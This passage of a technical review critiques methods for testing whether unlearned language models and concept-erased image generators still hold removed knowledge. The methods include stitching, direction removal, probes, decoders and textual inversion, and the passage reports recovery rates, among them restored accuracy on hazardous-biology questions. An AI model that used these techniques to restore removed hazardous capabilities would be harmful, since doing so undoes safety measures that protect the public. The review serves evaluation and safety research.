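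These results all come from one forum post, which tested one 7B model with one edited layer on short synthetic contracts. Facts that appear in thousands of training documents may be harder to restore so cleanly. The post also doesn't test the three-layer version behind Shen and colleagues' robustness figures. In that version, each edit changes the input to the next edited layer, so an attacker might have to find and remove three directions together. A developer could also spread the change over many directions, and one proposed defence relies on the smaller components of the change for this reason. That would make the change harder to find, but the layers before the first edit would still be identical to the original model's.

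## Stitching in the original model's hidden states

Direction removal works only if unlearning pushed the hidden states in a fairly consistent direction. *Stitching* replaces the unlearned model's hidden states at one layer with the original model's, so it doesn't depend on how unlearning changed them. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi did this to three models that had unlearned hazardous biology, and all three returned to roughly the original model's accuracy. Their controls showed that the recovered answers came from the original model's hidden states, so the recovery is weak evidence that the unlearned models had kept the knowledge.

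### A hybrid of two models

The original model is the *donor* and the unlearned model is the *receiver*. The experimenter runs both on the same question, overwrites the receiver's hidden states after layer l with the donor's at every token position, and lets the receiver finish with its own weights. If O stands for the original's layers and U for the unlearned model's, the output for a question x in a 32-layer model is

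output = U[l+1 to 32] ( O[1 to l] (x) )

The result is a hybrid of the original model's first l layers followed by the unlearned model's remaining layers. It discards everything the unlearned model's first l layers computed, including their processing of the question.

All three unlearned models were versions of Zephyr-7B. Sharma and Trivedi number RMU's three edited layers 6, 7 and 8 because they count from 1, whereas Dang and colleagues count from 0. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced ELM, which trains a model to continue text on the forgotten subject as the original model would if the writer were a novice rather than an expert. Here, ELM changed layers 5 to 8. SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is a version of NPO that lowers the probability of forget-set answers without comparing it to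 the original model's. It changed every layer here.

Only stitches before layer 8 are informative, because they keep some of the layers that RMU or ELM edited. A stitch at layer 8 or later replaces all of those layers, so the hybrid is the original model. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| | RMU | ELM | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
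| After unlearning | 30.3% | 24.2% | 46.0% |
| After stitching | 63.2% (layer 6), 65.8% (layer 7) | 62.5% (layer 7) | 65.4% (layer 14) |
| Edited layers still running | 2 (layer 6), 1 (layer 7) | 1 | 18 |

### How widely each edit is spread

To find where each edit acts, Sharma and Trivedi moved the stitch from layer to layer on a sample of 100 questions. RMU's accuracy jumped to the original model's level at layer 6, the first layer RMU had edited. ELM's accuracy rose gradually and recovered only when almost all of its edited layers were replaced. SimNPO's accuracy reached the original model's level only between layers 11 and 13.

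They then swapped small groups of layers between the models, using all 1,273 questions. Restoring the original layer 6 in the RMU model raised accuracy to 63%. (RMU never changed layers 1 to 5, so this is the same as stitching at layer 6, and the scores agree.) Restoring only layer 7 gave 62%, and restoring only layer 8 gave 47%. Inserting any one of RMU's three edited layers into the original model left its accuracy at 64% to 66%, while inserting all three cut it to 30%. ELM behaved similarly. Restoring layers 6 and 7 gave 60%, and restoring layers 7 and 8 gave 64%. Inserting one edited layer into the original model barely lowered its accuracy, but inserting layers 6 to 8 together cut it to 24%.

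Both edits therefore depend on several layers acting together. Training adjusted those layers jointly, so RMU's layers 7 and 8 probably learned to extend a shift that begins in layer 6, and probably have little effect on ordinary hidden states. The paper stresses that RMU recovers even though two edited layers still run after the stitch, but this is less impressive if those layers have almost no effect without layer 6.

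SimNPO's edit is much more spread out, and Sharma and Trivedi estimate that it covers eight to ten layers. Restoring a single layer raised accuracy to 55% at best, and restoring a group of four raised it to at most 62%. Inserting eight of SimNPO's layers into the original model never lowered its accuracy below 57%. In a reverse stitch, with SimNPO's layers first and the original's afterwards, the unlearning appeared only when SimNPO's layers extended up to layer 16.

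### Shuffling the answer options

Since the donor can answer questions on the subject, it may have supplied the answers. To test this, Sharma and Trivedi gave the donor the same question with the options in a different order, so that the right answer had a different letter. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia, and Canberra is option B in the receiver's prompt but option D in the donor's. The stitched model is using the receiver's version of the question if it answers B, and the donor's if it answers D.

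| | Right for the donor's order | Right for the receiver's order |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, layer 6 | 60.6% | 12.6% |
| RMU, layer 7 | 63.8% | 11.8% |
| ELM, layer 7 | 62.5% | 12.0% |
| SimNPO, layer 14 | 64.0% | 11.0% |

The stitched models followed the donor almost as accurately as they had with matching questions. The right-hand column suggests that the receiver's version had no influence. In the top row, the model missed the donor's letter 39.4% of the time. If those misses were spread evenly across the other three letters, the receiver's letter would come up 13.1% of the time, close to the 12.6% observed. In the other rows, the expected and observed rates also agree to within about a percentage point.

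This had to happen if the stitch worked at all, because a full stitch erases the receiver's version of the question. The control is still valuable because it shows that each answer depends on states computed by a model that never unlearned anything. Chen and colleagues made a similar point about soft tokens using random strings, but there an optimiser had to put the answer in, whereas here the donor does so by processing the question.

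The control doesn't show how much of the computation the donor had done by layer 6. The donor might already have computed an answer letter, or only encoded the question in a form that later layers could use. A narrower stitch gives some evidence. Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the state at the last token position, where the model produces its answer, and kept the receiver's own states everywhere else. With this stitch at layer 6, RMU scored 30.7%, compared with 30.6% with no stitch. At layer 7, ELM scored 24.0%, compared with 24.3%. Replacing the last five positions did no better for either model.

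The later layers therefore had to combine the donor's states for the rest of the question to reach an answer, rather than read the donor's chosen letter from the end of the prompt. That they could do this is expected, because from layer 9 onwards RMU and ELM have the same weights as the original. The later layers may also have supplied some of the facts, but the donor's early layers could have done so too, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

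The narrow stitch recovered about a third of what SimNPO had lost, reaching 52.1% when the last five positions were replaced at layer 14. By that depth, the model has had more layers to move information from the question to the end of the prompt.

### A receiver that never learned the facts

If stitching reveals what the receiver has kept, it should fail on a receiver that never had the knowledge. *TULIP* tests this on TOFU with two copies of Llama-3.1 8B, one trained on all 200 invented authors and the other on all but a forget set of ten. It runs both models on questions about those ten and replaces a single hidden state in the second model, at the position producing the next token, with the first model's.

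Without the replacement, the model that was never trained on the ten authors predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly. (It received the correct preceding tokens each time, and many words in TOFU's answers are easy to guess from context.) Replacing one vector with that of a model trained on those authors raised this to 100%, although the layer at which the replacement began to work varied widely from token to token.

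A perfectly unlearned model would therefore also seem to recover its knowledge under stitching. A successful stitch does show that the receiver's later layers can still turn the original's hidden states into the right answer, so unlearning hasn't removed the ability to use the knowledge. But TULIP's control has this ability too, and unlearning should preserve it because the same layers produce answers on every other subject.

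Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge that the donor may supply the knowledge, but their abstract still presents stitching as a way to extract it from the unlearned model. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) were less cautious in an earlier paper, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They made two 7B models unlearn well-known concepts such as Harry Potter, then restored parts of the original models' computation. They focused on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. An MLP multiplies each of its fixed *value vectors*, which are stored in the weights, by a coefficient that depends on the input, then outputs the sum.

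They measured recovery by how much closer the restored model's token scores came to the original's:

recovery = 1 − (squared distance after restoring) / (squared distance before)

Restoring the value vectors gave less than 0.001, while restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and only changes how the model retrieves it. The value-vector result suggests that unlearning barely changed those vectors in any way that mattered. The coefficient result is much weaker evidence, because the restored coefficients came from the original model as it processed the same question, and by the last few layers they already reflect the answer it was about to give.

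*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that most allowed high rates of restoration. But rates were also high for models that had been retrained without the forget set, starting from a pretrained checkpoint, and so had inherited general visual features from pretraining. For image classifiers too, then, a high restoration rate doesn't by itself show that an unlearned model kept something from the forget set.

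### Stitching in the opposite direction

An experimenter can avoid importing knowledge into the unlearned model by using it as the source of the hidden states. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) put the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The drop should be small if the states still carry the information and larger if unlearning deleted it.

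The original knows the answers, though, so its later layers might fill in whatever is missing. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the stitch with states from a model trained only on the retain set. They replaced states only at the positions that predict the key words of an answer, and compared the two falls in average log-probability:

erasure at a layer = (fall with the unlearned model's states) / (fall with the retain-only model's states)

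The score is a weighted average of the ratio across layers, with each layer's ratio capped between 0 and 1. It leaves out layers where the retain-only states make almost no difference and gives more weight to layers with a larger fall. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the states are no more useful than those of a model that never learned it.

In one example, a model trained to prefer "I don't know" had unlearned the fact that an author writes historical fiction. At layer 13, the retain-only model's states lowered the log-probability by 1.299 per token, which cuts a token's probability to about 27% of its original value. The unlearned model's states lowered it by only 0.299, leaving about 74%. The ratio of the second drop to the first is 0.23, and the score over all layers was 0.209. With the logit lens, the same fact scored 0.801, which would mean it was mostly erased.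 Lee and colleagues think the edit changed the format of the states so that the logit lens could no longer decode them, but the original model's later layers still could.

They also checked the score on models whose training history was known. For a forget set of 20 authors, a 1B model that had seen half of them scored 0.496. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained with the forget set from those trained without it. The best versions of four unlearning methods, chosen by other criteria, all scored below this threshold, on the side of models that had seen the authors. SimNPO scored 0.739, RMU 0.667, NPO 0.619 and gradient difference 0.515.

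This is better evidence of stored information than an ordinary stitch, because the retain-only baseline accounts for what the receiving model can do by itself. It still doesn't prove that the unlearned model holds the complete fact. Its hidden states might contain only a trace of the author that lets the original model's later layers retrieve the genre, and a model never trained on the author would lack that trace. Because the score is capped, a badly damaged model can score 1. The test also needs a retain-only model, which nobody has for Zephyr and hazardous biology.

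### What comes back without the donor

For the biology models, Sharma and Trivedi also tried removing a direction computed from the unlearned model alone, as Łucki and colleagues had done, but at a single layer. The direction was the difference between the model's average states on WMDP biology questions and on MMLU questions. They tested this on 891 held-out biology questions.

| | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
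| After unlearning | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Own direction removed | 48.9% | 39.4% |
| Random vector of the same length | 31.2% | 22.7% |

MMLU scores rose by only about one point for RMU and two for ELM, and random vectors recovered nothing. Since the method used no donor and applied the same fixed direction to every question, the recovered answers must have depended on information in the unlearned models.

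To work out what share of the lost accuracy this is, we can divide the gain by the gap to the original model:

RMU: (48.9 − 31.0) / (65.0 − 31.0) = 53%

ELM: (39.4 − 24.1) / (65.0 − 24.1) = 37%

The original model's 65.0% comes from all 1,273 questions, while the other figures come from 891 of them. If those 891 were chosen at random, the original should score within about two points of 65.0% on them. The share would then be between 50% and 56% for RMU and between 36% and 39% for ELM.

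A single direction at one layer may miss knowledge that is harder to reach, since Łucki and colleagues got 54.6% accuracy with RMU by removing directions at every layer. But a model trained on ordinary biology and none of the hazardous material would probably beat guessing too, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from general knowledge that RMU and ELM blocked along with the hazardous knowledge.

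For SimNPO, the only fixed vector the paper reports was computed using the original model. Adding the average difference between the original's hidden states and SimNPO's at layer 14 raised accuracy from 44.7% to 59.8%. One average can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of unseen questions, so this is much better evidence that the knowledge remained in the SimNPO model than the full stitch is. But MMLU accuracy also rose, from 48.9% to 54.9%, so part of the gain may have come from repairing general damage.

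Sharma and Trivedi also trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the answer from a model's hidden states. The probes predicted the letter of the right option 67% of the time on the original model, 53% on SimNPO, 33% on RMU and 32% on ELM. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 23% to 28%. The low figures for RMU and ELM agree with the results of Gandikota and colleagues, who found near-random probe accuracy at every layer of both and took it as a sign of effective erasure.

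A different probe, which classified each option as correct or incorrect, found more knowledge. It scored 63% on the original model, 59% on SimNPO, 51% on ELM and 48% on RMU. Some of this accuracy may come from the wording of the options, since a probe trained on labelled examples can learn what right answers tend to look like. But both probes were applied to the same models, so a near-random score from the probe that predicts the answer's letter doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the knowledge.

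## Reading hidden states for traces of forgotten knowledge

Sharma and Trivedi trained two kinds of probe on the same hidden states and got different results for how much biology was left in them. Reading has the advantage over steering and stitching that it doesn't change the hidden states, so it can't add information to them or disturb what they contain. But a probe is a trained model too, so some of the knowledge it appears to detect can come from the probe itself.

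### What a probe learns for itself

To make a linear probe, the experimenter freezes the model and records its hidden state h for a set of examples with known labels. Training fits a weight vector w and a constant b for each label, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score, w · h + b. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, weighted sums of the numbers in h are enough to separate the labels.

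A probe can predict labels accurately even if the model never learned them. Suppose a probe has to predict which country each of TOFU's invented authors comes from. Even in a model that was never trained on these authors, the hidden states reflect the spelling of their names. A probe trained on 150 of the authors could learn from their labels which kinds of surname go with which country, then do well on the other 50. It would be relying only on the model's general ability to represent names.

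Shuffling the labels before training the probe is a common check. Shuffled labels have no connection to the hidden states, so the probe should do no better than guessing. If it does, something other than the hidden states is producing the score, such as one label being much more common than the rest. Shuffling can't expose the probe that learned about surnames, though, because it destroys that pattern as well. To rule out that problem, the experimenter has to train the same probe on a never-trained control and count only the accuracy above the control's as a trace of the forget set. The biology probes were tested with shuffled labels but not compared with a never-trained control.

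### Image classifiers that stopped naming a class

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) included a never-trained control in tests on networks that sort photographs into classes. They made the networks forget whole classes, then trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer using labelled pictures of every class, including the forgotten ones. "Random labels" in the table means training the network to give wrong labels to the forgotten class. SalUn does the same but changes only the weights it rates as most relevant. SCRUB pushes predictions for the class away from the original network's, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set.

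After unlearning, none of these networks named the forgotten classes correctly more than 5.5% of the time. The probe recognised them far more often:

| | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
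| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |

The other rows should be compared with the bottom row, the control, which is a network retrained without the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, a probe could recognise that class 77.4% of the time in the control, because features learned from the other nine classes also help to identify the tenth. The probe scored about 15 points higher after unlearning with random labels or SalUn, which is good evidence of a trace, but it scored below the control after SCRUB or NegGrad+. On CIFAR-100, it scored below the control for all four methods, so it found nothing that a retrained network lacks. The clearest traces are on Tiny-ImageNet, where it scored 24 to 27 points above the control for all four.

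Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, found a similar difference between datasets with another test, which compares pictures with a prototype of each class. Networks unlearned with random labels scored about 52 points above the retrained network on CIFAR-10, but close to it on CIFAR-100.

Habbati and colleagues also varied which weights could change. The forgotten class was equally recoverable whether they trained the weights SalUn chose, the same number of randomly chosen weights, or all the weights. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient fell in the final layers, so all three versions changed much the same part of the network. When they froze those layers and trained only the earlier ones, the network still stopped predicting the class, and a linear classifier could still separate it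 from the others.

A network can appear to forget a class when only its last layer changes. That layer holds one weight vector per class, and in a well-trained network the vector points toward the average hidden state for the class. If the average and the vector are both (1, 0), the class scores 1. If the vector changes to (−0.5, 0), the score falls to −0.5, although the hidden states are the same. Gao and colleagues prove that a form of gradient ascent reverses the vector like this under idealised conditions, including fixed averages. In practice, training only the last layer with random labels cut accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero and kept 93.4% on the others, slightly better than training the whole network.

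Their remedy ties each class's vector to its average, so that turning one also moves the other. Results varied widely between unlearning methods. With random labels, the network still named the forgotten CIFAR-10 class 80.7% of the time, so it had hardly forgotten it. With UNSIR, it did so 12.9% of the time, and the probe's accuracy fell to 31.2%. Gao and colleagues count a probe score below the retrained network's as an improvement. But if the aim is a network that behaves as if it had never seen the class, the target is the retrained network's score of 77.4%, and 31.2% is further from that than the 92.5% left by ordinary random-label training.

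### Two bounds on what leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that language models can hide information in a similar way, and that the hidden states can hold any amount of information that the output doesn't reveal. Their theorem concerns a direction v in which the final hidden state can move with almost no effect on the output, because all the token scores change by nearly the same amount. If moving one unit along v changes three scores by Wv = (2.1, 2.0, 1.9), the common value is 2 and ε, the largest deviation from it, is 0.1.

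Let S be the meaning of the right answer, C the context, R the final hidden state and Z the next token. The state's position along v is a signal μ_S, which depends on the answer, plus random noise with variance τ². The theorem bounds the information about the answer in the hidden state from below, and the information in the output from above:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

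I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. If μ_S is normally distributed with variance 4 and τ² is 1, the hidden state contains at least 1.16 bits of information about the answer. If ε is 0.1, the output reveals at most 0.06 bits.

The proof of the lower bound uses only the position along v and calculates how much of the signal remains despite the noise. The proof of the upper bound compares two possible answers, s and s′. Their token scores differ by (μ_s − μ_s′)Wv, and once the common value cancels, no score differs by more than ε · |μ_s − μ_s′|.

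The theorem's assumptions are harder to accept than its conclusion. It assumes normally distributed noise that is independent of both the context and the answer. In an ordinary language model, the context determines the hidden state exactly, so any noise independent of both C and S would have to be zero.

The output bound has a related problem. It measures how much the next token adds to what the context already reveals about S. The model picks that token using only the context and chance, so I(S; Z | C) is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. The lower bound is also vacuous when there are finitely many possible answers, because μ_S then has zero entropy power.

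The basic point doesn't depend on the theorem, because softmax ignores a change common to all the scores whatever the noise.

### A new decoder for every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained a new output matrix for each layer of several unlearned models. Each matrix started as a copy of the model's own and was trained to produce the forget set's answers from that layer's hidden states. They used 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. On TOFU, almost all the methods they tried leaked more from hidden layers than from the output. On a benchmark of news articles, models unlearned by NPO and two related methods dated a party mentioned in the news to 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the matrices trained on layer 28 of all three models gave the correct year, 2005.

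A decoder that writes text can find things that a classifier choosing among four letters would miss, but it can also learn more from its own training data instead of reading it from the hidden states. In Llama-2 7B, an output matrix has about 131 million entries, and the question-answering part of the news test supplied only about 80 training questions. For TOFU, the paper does not describe keeping each author's questions together when splitting them into training and test sets. If one author's questions were in both sets, the decoder could learn from a training answer that the author writes historical fiction and use that to answer a test question. Running the same decoders on a model trained only on the retain set would measure this effect, but the paper reports no such control.

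The proposed fix, called PARS, makes the decoders part of unlearning. It minimises

L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe

where L_probe is the average loss of decoders trained to extract the forget set from several chosen layers. The minus sign rewards the model for making even the best decoders fail.

The results on TOFU are modest. Before unlearning, the model's answers implied the truth 26.7% of the time. NPO, which PARS builds on, reduced this to 18.6%, and PARS reduced it to 13.0%. With 64 tries per question, the figures were 84.3%, 75.9% and 73.7%. The paper's introduction describes an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 tries, but a fall from 84.3% to 73.7% is a reduction of 13%.

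PARS may also suppress the forget-set text too strongly. It scored −104.6 on a measure based on how probable the model finds that text, while every other model scored between −1.8 and −6.3. A model that had never seen the authors would be unlikely to give ordinary biographical sentences such low probabilities.

### Comparing a model with its former self

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states without a probe, before unlearning, after it, and after *relearning*, a short round of fine-tuning meant to restore the lost performance. One of their measures is how far the states drifted, averaged over layers, in the plane of the two directions along which the original model's states vary most. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is close to 1 when inputs with similar states in one model also have similar states in the other.

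A single request to forget paper abstracts and computer code barely changed the hidden states of Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues then made 100 consecutive requests, using gradient ascent at three learning rates, and retrained the model on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | Drift | Forget / retain accuracy after relearning | Drift |
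|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 9.6 | 80.8% / 65.2% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 11.5 | 80.0% / 65.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% / 1.8% | 104.6 |

All three models had become nearly useless, but measuring the drift before any relearning showed which of them could recover. Accuracy alone would not have shown this.

That the forget-set score recovered is weak evidence that the model had kept that text, because relearning supplied it again. The retain-set score is more informative because it rose from 6.2% to 65.0% at the middle learning rate, even though the relearning data came from the forget set. The model must have kept most of its ability to predict retain-set text, and gradient ascent had suppressed that ability.

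Drift is a less reliable guide across methods. Xu and colleagues report one case of what they call seemingly irreversible forgetting without collateral damage, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9%. Drift before relearning was 11.8, almost the same as in the middle row of the table, where recovery was complete. But this model relearned on half of the retain set, while in the main experiments as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Whether the forgetting is "irreversible" therefore depends on the relearning data. The retain score also fell by 9.6 points, so the collateral damage was not negligible.

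A model can closely resemble the original without keeping the forgotten content. A model retrained without a few authors, for example, should do so because it learned everything else from the same data. A large change doesn't prove deletion either. RMU adds a large vector to the hidden states, yet Łucki and colleagues restored all the accuracy their RMU model had lost by removing one direction per layer. Still, the measures seem somewhat related to recovery. Peleg and colleagues calculated them for 53 or 54 models and found a correlation of 0.43 between higher CKA and more successful steering.

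### Clusters for known subjects, scatter for unknown ones

Peleg and colleagues wanted a measure that needs neither the original model nor a trained probe. They start from the same anonymised differences as the steering attack but compare only their directions. They hypothesise that replacing a subject's names shifts the hidden state in a consistent direction if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and in scattered directions if it doesn't.

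They take one difference per question, using hidden states averaged over all the tokens. They divide these differences into ten batches, average each batch, and scale each average to length 1, which gives ten directions. The main scatter score is the average squared distance between pairs of directions, which equals 2 minus twice their average cosine similarity. If two batches gave (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their squared distance would be 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. The squared distance is 0 for identical directions and 2 for perpendicular ones.

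The text for each question includes the correct answer, so the measure tests only how the model's hidden states respond to the names, not whether the model can supply the answer.

They compared 96 question-answer pairs about Harry Potter with 100 from TOFU on ten models that had never been trained on TOFU. At layer 18, the scatter score averaged 0.68 for Harry Potter and 1.28 for TOFU, and it was lower for Harry Potter in every model. The gap ranged from 0.223 versus 1.316 in Gemma-2B to 1.116 versus 1.151 in Qwen2.5-14B.

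The size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it. The two subjects are 18.9 standard deviations apart at layers chosen to maximise the separation, but 3.0 apart at a fixed 80% of each model's depth. In a check of different batch sizes on nine models, the separation is 0.74 with the same ten batches (p = 0.10). The direction is the same throughout, but an auditor couldn't use the 18.9 figure to judge how well the measure would work on a subject whose status they didn't already know.

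### One world against many authors

A difference between the two sets of questions could produce the scatter even without any difference in knowledge. The Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world, so the same names recur, and the procedure always replaces each name in the same way, such as "Hogwarts" with "Crystal Academy". Two batches of these questions therefore share many substitutions, and their average differences should point in similar directions even in a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter.

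The TOFU questions are a random sample, so a hundred of them would cover nearly 80 of the 200 authors, each with a different name and replacement. Two batches would share few substitutions, and their differences should scatter even in a model that fully remembered every author.

The paper's appendix adds two more known subjects, Star Wars and a second set of Harry Potter questions. Every measure separates both from TOFU. But each is a single fictional world compared with TOFU's collection of authors, so the same objection applies.

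Several tests could answer it. An experimenter could write a hundred questions about 80 famous real authors, which should cluster if knowledge determines the score and scatter if variety does. They could also write questions about a single invented world that no model has read about, and test whether those scatter. The simplest test would be to train a model on TOFU and measure the same 100 questions before and after. If the scatter score stayed near 1.28 once the model could answer them, it would not be measuring knowledge.

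### What the geometry predicts after unlearning

Peleg and colleagues also used the measure on models that had unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. They emphasise that gradient ascent on Llama-3 8B cut the overlap between the model's replies and the reference answers to zero but left the geometry "nearly unchanged". That description of the geometry is true for Harry Potter but not for the other two subjects. The table gives the scatter scores before and after gradient ascent, which cut the overlap to zero in all nine cases.

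| | Harry Potter | Star Wars | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.507 → 0.717 | 0.516 → 0.521 | 0.379 → 0.598 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.594 → 0.534 | 0.529 → 0.797 | 0.416 → 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.534 → 0.275 | 0.557 → 0.417 | 0.395 → 0.284 |

The Harry Potter result for Llama-3 may also be a mistake. Its score of 0.534 and two related measures match those of the unmodified Qwen model to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

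The Qwen results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. All three subjects became more tightly clustered after gradient ascent, which would mean that Qwen knew them better after unlearning than before. More likely, the edit made Qwen's hidden states more alike in general.

Steering recovered no correct words from any of the nine models. The knowledge may have survived in a form that steering can't recover, or clustering may persist even when the knowledge is gone. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

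Across all five unlearning methods, higher scatter scores went with less recovery by an attack that puts five question–answer pairs on the subject in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51). For steering, a wider spread of the differences went with more recovery (correlation +0.48), but this spread was measured differently from the scatter score. The spread of the raw hidden states correlated at +0.45 with the success of an optimised text suffix. That attack used the first eight tokens of the correct answer as its target, so its success is weak evidence of what the model had stored.

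Peleg and colleagues suggest, but had not tested, that examples in the prompt work through a single coherent direction, while steering and optimised suffixes benefit from many directions to exploit. Without an explanation for the sign, an auditor who found a high scatter score wouldn't know whether to be reassured.

The correlations come from only 44 or 45 models, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ranks. No model gained more than two correct answers out of 25 from the example-based attack. The average gain was about one answer for Shakespeare and none for the other subjects. Shakespeare also had the tightest clusters, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between subjects rather than how thoroughly the models had forgotten them.

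Some of the models had hardly unlearned anything. The paper counts unlearning as successful if overlap with the reference answers is below 0.10 and other knowledge survives. Llama-3's overlap on Harry Potter was 0.062 before any unlearning and 0.063 after RMU, so RMU was counted as successful.

### Decodable and usable

Information is *decodable* if someone with labelled examples can train a probe to extract it from the hidden states. It is *usable* if the model's own later layers can turn it into the answer, perhaps after a small change such as removing one direction. Information can be decodable without being usable. In Gao and colleagues' retrained network, a probe identified the missing CIFAR-10 class from the hidden states 77.4% of the time, although the network had never learned to name that class.

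Samanta and colleagues measured both properties in their small networks, which had stopped reporting feature B. The table covers 30 networks in which B shared an axis with another feature, A. It shows the probability that each reader scores an input with B higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| | First part of the network frozen | First part trained too |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
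| Flexible probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Flexible probe, slight noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |
| Network's own output, constant restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |

In the left column, B is decodable and usable. In the right column, only the flexible probe, built from decision trees, still finds B fairly often. Adding noise equal to a tenth of the hidden state's typical size makes that probe fail too. A trace of B remains, but it is too faint for the network's last layer to use.

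B was weakened mostly by the part of training meant to protect the other features. When Samanta and colleagues trained the networks only on the 15 other features, B's contribution to the hidden state shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025 if B still appeared in the inputs, but stayed at 0.2 if it never did. B was independent of the other features, so it interfered with their reconstruction without helping to predict them, and training nearly removed it. Facts in a language model are rarely so independent. Training can't easily remove knowledge about one author if some of it also helps the model describe others.

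Deleting the shared axis directly would have stopped a linear probe from decoding B, but it would also have increased the error on A. LEACE, a standard method for removing linearly decodable information, lowered the probe's score on B to 0.502 but more than doubled A's error.

A model can also use information that a simple probe almost entirely misses. On Sharma and Trivedi's RMU model, the probe that predicted the answer's letter did little better than guessing, yet removing a single direction restored about half of the lost accuracy. The model's later layers had been trained on far more text than any probe, and had learned to use such hidden states.

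## Erased concepts in image generators

Developers also edit image generators to remove concepts such as parachutes, churches or the style of Van Gogh, which is called *concept erasure*. An edited model asked for a parachute draws something else, but several groups have made edited models draw parachutes again without changing the weights, by altering either the text embedding or the random noise from which the picture starts. Both attacks usually begin with pictures of the erased concept, so the recovered content may come from those pictures rather than from the model.

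### How a prompt turns noise into a picture

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that represents an image as an array of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. Generation starts from an array of random numbers. At each step, a network called the denoiser estimates the noise in the current array, and the program removes part of that noise. After about 50 steps, a decoder converts the array into an image.

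A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoiser reads at every step through its *cross-attention* layers. The program runs the denoiser with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(z, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)]

Here z is the unfinished picture, t is the step, c is the embedded prompt and α sets the strength. If one number in the estimate is 1.0 without the prompt and 1.4 with "church", an α of 7.5 makes it 4.0.

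Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the denoiser to respond to the concept's name in the opposite way. Its target is

ε(z, t) − η · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)]

with both estimates taken from the original model. When η is 1, the 1.4 in the example becomes 0.6, so the word "church" now steers the picture away from churches. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without training, so that the name calls up something else. Both edits target what the model does with the name, and neither directly targets its ability to draw the object.

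### A new word for a forgotten object

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, attacked seven erasure methods with *textual inversion*, which finds a word vector for whatever a few sample pictures show. They added known noise n to a sample picture, gave the denoiser a vector v as its prompt, and adjusted v to minimise the average of

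‖n − ε(z, v, t)‖²

For objects, they used 30 pictures and 1,000 steps and kept the denoiser frozen. They then generated 500 new pictures of each object, using the new word in place of the object's name, and counted how many a standard image classifier recognised.

| | Original model | ESD: name → new word | UCE: name → new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 79.6% | 0.8% → 87.4% | 10.0% → 82.2% |
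| Parachute | 96.2% | 0.0% → 94.2% | 1.6% → 94.2% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 0.0% → 81.6% | 0.4% → 99.4% |
| Tench (a fish) | 79.6% | 0.3% → 59.7% | 0.0% → 20.6% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 0.0% → 28.6% | 0.2% → 18.6% |
| Average of ten objects | 77.9% | 0.2% → 60.1% | 2.9% → 59.4% |

Two of the seven methods alter only the generation procedure, not the weights, so the knowledge is certainly still in the model. Using versions of the attack adapted to these methods, Pham and colleagues got averages of 76.2% and 79.5%, about the same as the original model's. The lower averages for ESD and UCE could mean that those edits destroyed some of the knowledge, or just that the attack is worse at getting around them.

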